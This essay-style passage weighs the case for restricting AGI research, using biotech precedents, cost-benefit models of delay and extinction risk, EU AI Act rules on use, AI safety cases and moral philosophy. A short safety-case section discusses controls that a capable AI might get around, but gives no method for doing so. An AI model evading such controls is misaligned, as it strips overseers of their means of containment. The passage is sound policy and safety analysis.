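Biologists have restrained their own research several times, with mixed results. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that bacteria with added genes for toxins, antibiotic resistance or tumour viruses might escape from a laboratory. As far as anyone knows, laboratories everywhere complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules requiring stricter containment for more dangerous experiments.

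The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these rules into guidelines in 1976. They bound only institutions with federal funding, although companies largely followed them too. In one violation in 1977, a San Francisco team competing to clone the rat insulin gene used genetic material the NIH had not yet certified, and later destroyed the results. The NIH relaxed the guidelines from 1979 as evidence accumulated that the danger was smaller than feared. Restraint had delayed some experiments by months, made many others safer and permanently stopped very few.

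The American government imposed a later pause by withholding funding. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and other pathogens at federal laboratories, it stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The pause halted 21 projects, but the NIH later let 10 of them continue. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a new system for reviewing such experiments. It soon approved more work on altered bird flu under that system.

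The US pause on funding for some gain-of-function virus research, which began in 2014, bound only researchers who depended on American grants. The government asked privately funded laboratories to pause voluntarily and had no authority over foreign laboratories it did not fund. The main dispute has been over which experiments the pause covered. In 2016 the NIH decided that it did not cover experiments on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, which the NIH partly funded, and critics still disagree. The pause led to closer review of a small number of projects, but there is little evidence on whether it reduced dangerous research worldwide or moved some of it abroad.

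He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, broke a shared norm against starting pregnancies with edited embryos. The organisers of an international summit had said in 2015 that doing so would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Chinese guidelines also forbade it. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to make them resistant to HIV, and a third child followed. The edits did not match the natural mutation he had wanted to copy. A Chinese court found that he had forged ethics documents and sentenced him to three years in prison.

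After He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018, other scientists condemned him. A Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, announced similar plans in 2019 but did not go ahead after the health ministry called them premature. China made implanting gene-edited embryos a crime in 2021. By 2025 nobody else had announced such a birth, although American start-ups were raising money to develop the technique. The norm against editing embryos for pregnancy seems to have kept most other scientists from trying, though it did not stop He.

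People who ignore a safety norm are probably less careful than those who respect it, which may explain He Jiankui's carelessness. A restriction without enforcement will therefore tend to leave the research to less careful people. But they would displace more careful researchers only if they did a large share of the work, and He Jiankui, with a small team and a few patients, did not replace the laboratories that held back.

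Training a frontier model is harder to hide than the embryo editing He Jiankui did in secret, because it takes a huge number of chips and a great deal of electricity. In other respects the precedents are discouraging. Berg and his colleagues asked for a delay of only a few months to a short list of experiments, before there was a biotechnology industry to object. AI developers would have to give up large revenues, possibly for years. The harm from He's defection also fell mainly on three children and their families, so the norm was still worth having after he broke it. If a single AGI could cause a catastrophe, one developer who succeeded in building it despite the restriction might undo the benefit of everyone else's restraint.

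## What would justify restriction

A restriction that one careless developer can undo may lower the risk of catastrophe only slightly, while everyone who obeys it still gives something up. Lowering the risk is therefore necessary to justify a restriction, but not sufficient. The reduction must also outweigh what people give up, or in the earlier notation, (*p* − *q*)*L* must be greater than *C*. There must also be no less restrictive measure that would work as well. If requiring grid operators to test their AI would prevent the same disasters, there would be no need to stop anyone's research.

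### The cost of delay in lives

Suppose AGI would prevent 6 million deaths a year, for example by speeding up the search for cancer treatments. That would be about a tenth of all deaths, since Bostrom estimates that disease, ageing and other misfortunes kill 170,000 people a day, or 62 million a year. Over a five-year delay, 30 million people would die whom AGI would have saved. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, the delay would save as many lives on average as it loses if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by 30 million ÷ 8 billion, or 0.375 percentage points.

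This is a low bar. In the simple delay model, whose numbers were also invented, a five-year delay lowered the risk by 7 points even with slow learning. But the bar moves a long way with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Lives lost to a five-year delay | Break-even reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 30 million | 0.375 points |
| AGI prevents only 3 million deaths a year | 15 million | 0.19 points |
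| AGI prevents all 62 million deaths a year | 310 million | 3.9 points |
| A catastrophe also prevents 80 billion future lives | 30 million | 0.03 points |
| A catastrophe kills 1 billion people | 30 million | 3 points |
| A catastrophe kills 10 million people | 30 million | No reduction is enough |

Preventing a catastrophe that would kill ten million people would not justify a delay that led to 30 million deaths, even if the catastrophe were otherwise certain. The case for a long delay therefore depends mostly on the chance of a much worse catastrophe.

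Nobody knows how many deaths AGI would prevent. New drugs would still need clinical trials, and weaker AI that stayed legal might help find some of the same cures, so delay could cause fewer than 30 million deaths. It could cause far more if AGI would have led to a treatment for ageing.

Discounting (counting later harm for less than earlier harm) raises the break-even reduction in risk if the catastrophe would come long after the deaths that the delay causes. With a gap of 30 years and a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, it rises from 0.375 to 0.91 percentage points. Counting future generations lowers the break-even reduction. If humanity could last another billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth 10 million years of that future, which is more than would be lost through any realistic delay.

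### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. His timing formula counts only people alive today. He assumes they would live 40 more years on average without the launch and 1,400 if it succeeds, because medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. An immediate launch with a probability *x* of killing everyone therefore lengthens expected life if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below 97 per cent.

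The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If a successful launch added only 20 years to people's lives, the same formula would give a threshold of 33 per cent. Discounting matters almost as much. With the full 1,400 years but a 3 per cent discount rate, the threshold is 44 per cent, because most of the extra years are too distant to count for much.

Bostrom's assumptions also make delay much harder to justify than the example of 6 million deaths a year does. At his annual death rate of 1 in 40, nearly 12 per cent of people would die during a five-year delay. If the risk of an immediate launch were 50 per cent, the delay would have to lower it by about 6 percentage points to be worthwhile. If the risk were below about 11 per cent, the delay could not be worthwhile even if it made the launch perfectly safe.

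The old and the sick have more to gain from an early launch of AGI because they may not survive a delay, and people whose lives are bad now have less to lose. Bostrom infers that a policy giving extra weight to the worst-off should favour an earlier launch. But he does not recommend a particular policy, and he leaves the interests of future generations to later work.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects to publishing the calculation without that later work, since policymakers may act on half of the analysis. He also doubts that it reflects what living people want, because most of them care about more than their own lifespan. He expects that the average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Even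 a LessWrong commenter who defended Bostrom's paper would not argue that counting only existing people was correct.

Delay, like building AGI, puts people at risk without their consent, such as a patient who would otherwise have lived to see a cure. The demand for consent is attractive, but Haggstrom applies it only to building, because he treats not building as the default. Someone who accepts Bostrom's comparison with a fatal illness would not accept that default.

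### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones calculates the highest risk of human extinction worth taking for higher living standards. He assumes that AI raises economic growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year but carries a single, immediate risk of killing everyone. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year.

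Whether restricting AGI research is justified depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists describe this with a number, γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2 or more, well-being has an upper limit, and someone who is already comfortable gains little from becoming much richer.

| γ | Highest acceptable risk with 10% growth | With 10% growth and half the death rate | With infinite consumption |
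|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

If γ is 2, even infinite wealth justifies a risk of only 7.1 per cent, because well-being has an upper limit. *The Economics of p(doom)* similarly finds that once γ is above 1, society should tolerate very little risk of extinction, however fast AI makes the economy grow. Unlike with wealth, Jones can weigh longer lives directly against the risk of extinction, because a lower death rate and a lower risk of extinction both make people more likely to survive.

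Giving more weight to the future can either raise or lower the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, lowering the discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI doesn't affect death rates. If AI halves death rates, the same change raises it from 30 to 91 per cent, since countless later generations would also live longer. So the common view that concern for the future always favours caution is true only if AI cannot greatly benefit future people.

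At these risks, launching AI is better than never having it, but not necessarily better than waiting. A patient might accept a 29 per cent chance of dying in an operation if it were her only hope, but not if a better surgeon would be available next month. Jones recognises that it may be best to wait while safety improves. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds this possibility to the model, along with economic growth that does not depend on advanced AI. He finds that such growth weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

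### Spending on safety instead

A society could also pay for more safety research without restricting AGI research. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that somebody will develop AI and asks how much that safety research would be worth. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the annual output per person of about $85,000.

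In his main example, half of the risk cannot be prevented, and spending a whole year's output would eliminate half of the rest. Spending nearly 16 per cent of output every year for a decade would still be worthwhile. In most of the cases he tries, spending at least 1 per cent of output is justified, which would be nearly $300 billion a year in the United States. The exceptions are cases where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

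Jones gets these results without counting future generations. Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they think governments should rely on. An appeal to the vast number of possible future people would also justify ruinous sacrifices by people alive now, and democratic governments cannot base policy on it.

Safety spending is much less restrictive than a ban, but it is not a perfect substitute. Jones's model relies on a guess about how effective that spending is, and some tests take time regardless of funding, such as those that require a grid operator to gain a full season of experience.

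### Slower development without a ban

The drawbacks of slowing down also depend on how developers use the time. In Gan's model, a laboratory can devote all its compute to safety research at first, then follow the development path it would otherwise have taken. Because its compute quadruples every year, capability research that would have taken half of its compute takes only an eighth after a year's delay, and the laboratory can use the rest for safety.

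Gan looks for the version in which customers lose the least, while the risk of catastrophe stays below roughly 1 per cent a month and no stage of development is delayed by more than a year. That version devotes 7.5 months to safety research, and customers lose 4.1 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. If safety research is only just productive enough to meet both limits, customers lose 13 per cent, and an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe remains. Neither estimate of customers' losses includes patients who die waiting for a cure, so these estimates cannot replace the comparison in lives.

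A fixed delay may turn out too short or too long. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) propose that a regulator cap how fast a company may expand a technology and adjust the cap as evidence comes in. People learn about a technology by using it more widely and by waiting to see what happens. In their model, wider use is risky because nobody can reverse it, while waiting postpones the benefits. For example, a regulator might allow an AI to control one electrical substation, then a town's power grid, then a region's, with each step depending on how the last one went.

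Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy guarantees society a better worst case than the cap, even if the company knows more than the regulator and cares too little about harm to others. If such a company goes slower than the cap, it does so because it expects to learn something useful, and society benefits from that caution too. The cap is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator will not later have a reason to abandon. However, the proof assumes that the regulator sets the cap in society's interest and can enforce it. A regulator as careless as the operators might raise the cap too soon.

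### The cost of enforcement

Restriction can also do harm beyond lost cures, and Bostrom lists many possibilities. A ban with an exemption for national security could move AI research into the military, where the public would know less about it. A short pause might become permanent, or the authorities that enforce it might gain enough control over computing to threaten people's freedom. If a pause came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse another one when it was needed.

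These drawbacks vary with the form of restriction. Bostrom is least worried about a leading developer using up its own lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer but is more likely to continue after it has stopped being useful. A worldwide ban could prevent displacement but would leave no country where research could continue if the ban turned out to be a mistake. Justifying a worldwide ban therefore requires a larger expected reduction in risk than justifying a six-month delay by one company.

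### Rules on use

The main alternative is to leave research alone and regulate what people do with its results. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, takes this approach to critical infrastructure. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

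A company that sells such a system has to assess its dangers, test it for its intended purpose, document how it works and design it so that people can supervise and stop it. The operator has to follow the instructions, have trained people supervise the system, and suspend use if a serious risk appears. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover (for a large company, whichever is higher).

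These duties come close to a ban on careless handover, but they have gaps. The seller of an AI for infrastructure normally assesses its own compliance, much as Boeing's employees did for the 737 MAX. An AI that balances supply and demand also may not count as a safety component, since the 2024 text describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but are not needed for it to function, such as water pressure monitors.

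The duties have not started either. They were due in August 2026 for AI in critical infrastructure and in August 2027 for AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws, such as lifts. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards were not ready. An operator can therefore install an AI before the duties apply, and the Act generally does not cover such a system until its design changes significantly.

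Audits can check whether companies follow their own safety procedures, and Illinois has passed an audit law for AI. How much an audit would help the grid depends on which companies are audited, because an auditor who visits only the developer will not discover that the utility never practiced returning to manual control.

### Safety cases

A more demanding rule would forbid a handover until someone had made a convincing argument that it was safe. Engineers call such an argument a safety case, and six British industries already use them. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapt the method to advanced AI. For a power grid, their six steps might look like this:

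1. The developer describes the whole system, including the AI, its monitoring software and the people who supervise it.
2. It lists the outcomes that must not happen, such as a blackout that spreads to neighbouring countries.
3. It justifies its assumptions about the setting, for instance that manual controls still work.
4. It divides the system into smaller parts.
5. It shows that no part is likely to cause one of these outcomes by itself.
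6. It shows that the parts are also unlikely to cause one together, for example when several copies of the AI react to the same price.

Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument for the later steps. The simplest is that the AI is too weak to cause a catastrophe in any setting. If it is not, the developer can argue that controls would stop it, perhaps because it can send commands only through a device that rejects dangerous ones. If the AI could get around the controls, the developer has to argue that it reliably behaves well. And if people can no longer judge this for themselves, they may have to rely on the advice of other AI systems that have earned their trust. The last two arguments are much harder to make, and Clymer and colleagues expect them to require new research.

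An evaluator then decides whether the probability of catastrophe is low enough, for example 0.1 per cent. Clymer and colleagues also suggest hearing the opposing case, as in a trial, and withdrawing approval if new evidence undermines the argument. The catastrophes they consider can involve as few as thousands of deaths. A limit of 0.1 per cent per system would not be enough for a whole industry. If 200 utilities each ran an independent system with exactly that risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 18 per cent.

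People can also prepare a safety case carelessly. In September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had recently prepared a safety case for it. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people involved had missed the danger because they assumed the aircraft, which had been flying for more than 30 years, was safe anyway. A utility whose AI has worked well all winter could also assume that it is safe.

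### Whether rules on use can work in a careless society

Premise 2 of the futility argument describes what people are willing to do, but rules can change what they actually do. An operator that skips tests to save money may run them if the fine for skipping would cost more. Rules help less when carelessness has other causes. An overloaded reviewer can approve a safety case without comment, just as they might approve a software change, and a fine will not help an engineer notice a danger she does not believe exists.

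If regulators and legislators are careless too, restricting research may fail along with the rules on use. But restriction may be easier to enforce, because only a few companies have the chips to train frontier models, whereas a regulator of use has to watch thousands of operators and understand what each one does with its AI. A limit on training also remains useful if one operator, such as a water company, lies about its tests. Rules on use can cover the weaker AI that restriction still allows to be sold, but they do not prevent accidents inside a laboratory.

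The model of careless handover can show how much it matters whether these rules succeed. Suppose restriction causes 30 million deaths, as in the five-year delay. Suppose also that one catastrophe in ten would kill all 8 billion people and the others would kill ten million each, for an average of 809 million deaths. As before, restriction lowers the probability from 80 to 50 per cent that a dangerous system becomes available.

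| Probability of careless handover | Reduction in risk from restriction | Lives saved on average | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (rules on use have no effect) | 7.7 points | 62 million | 32 million saved |
| 56% (rules have some effect) | 4.8 points | 39 million | 9 million saved |
| 10% (rules work well) | 0.9 points | 7 million | 23 million lost |

With these numbers, restriction is worthwhile unless rules on use work well. Critics of restriction who recommend regulating use instead must therefore believe that operators will become careful. That is a reasonable hope, but it conflicts with the futility argument, whose supporters expect operators to stay careless.

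### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

A researcher may accept all this and still see no reason to stop working on AGI, because a colleague would take the job. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job in chemical and biological warfare research. The scientist agrees the research should not happen but points out, correctly, that someone equally capable would otherwise do it.

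Glover did not think people must refuse to take part in wrongdoing whatever the consequences, so he could not simply dismiss the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. But he warned that people use it too easily, because refusing can have side effects. A researcher who resigns may encourage others to do the same, and her replacement may work more slowly. The replacement may also be less careful, which would be a reason for her to stay.

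Sometimes each person makes a difference that is too small to notice. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who each steal the lunch of one villager. The next week they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes a single bean from each of the 100 villagers' bowls. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, yet all of them go hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm. The same applies if thousands of researchers each make a small improvement to a dangerous AGI system.

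In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if the act itself makes no difference. In his example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither made things worse, because he would have died anyway, but each acted wrongly because together they killed him. Likewise, if two companies each release a system that would cause a catastrophe alone, neither can excuse itself by saying that the other would have caused it anyway.

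Parfit also criticised people who ignore tiny chances when the stakes are enormous. If a researcher's refusal had a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the deaths of 8 billion people, it would save 8,000 lives on average. But she would also have to weigh the chance that her refusal made things worse, which may be just as large.

The excuse that someone else would do the research anyway is even weaker as an objection to a law. A scientist who resigns can be replaced, but a law that covers every laboratory also applies to the replacement. A government can therefore prevent research that no scientist could prevent by resigning. If the law can't reach some researchers, whether the government should still act depends on how much research they would do and how carefully they would do it.

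### Professor Procrastinate

A government that can stop AGI research may still wonder whether it should, since the best outcome would be to build AGI and use it carefully. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discuss a similar choice in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He is the best person to review it and has the time, so it would be best if he accepted and wrote the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it. If he declines, someone else will write a slightly worse review.

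Possibilists believe that he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to him. Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, believe that he should decline, because if he accepted, he wouldn't write the review. But possibilists are telling him to do something that will turn out badly, and actualists seem to let him escape a duty through his own laziness, although Jackson and Pargetter insist that he still ought to accept *and* write.

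If society is like the professor, accepting the review corresponds to building AGI, and writing it corresponds to testing AGI before giving it control of a critical system. A possibilist would allow the research and demand that people test. If they didn't, the fault would lie in their failure to test, but the catastrophe would still happen. An actualist who believed that people wouldn't test would restrict the research, provided the weaker AI they used instead was less dangerous. So an actualist who accepts premise 2 has a reason to support restriction.

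However, society is not one person. Unlike the professor, who can choose to write his review, a researcher cannot make a distant utility company test its AI, so the company's carelessness is a fact about her situation. Possibilists only ask people to make the best use of their own future choices, so they can agree with actualists that she should take the carelessness of others into account. The two views conflict only when the same agent decides both whether to build the system and whether to use it carefully, as a developer does when it tests a dangerous model on its own computers.

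Real agents are also seldom certain of what they will do. Suppose the professor's review would be worth 10 points, his colleague's would be worth 6, and having no review would be worth nothing. An actualist would tell him to accept if he was more than 60 per cent likely to write the review. He could raise that probability by giving a friend a large cheque to cash if he missed the deadline. A government can similarly make careful use more likely by requiring by law a sound safety case before every handover. An actualist could then support restricting the research until that law was in force and operators were obeying it.
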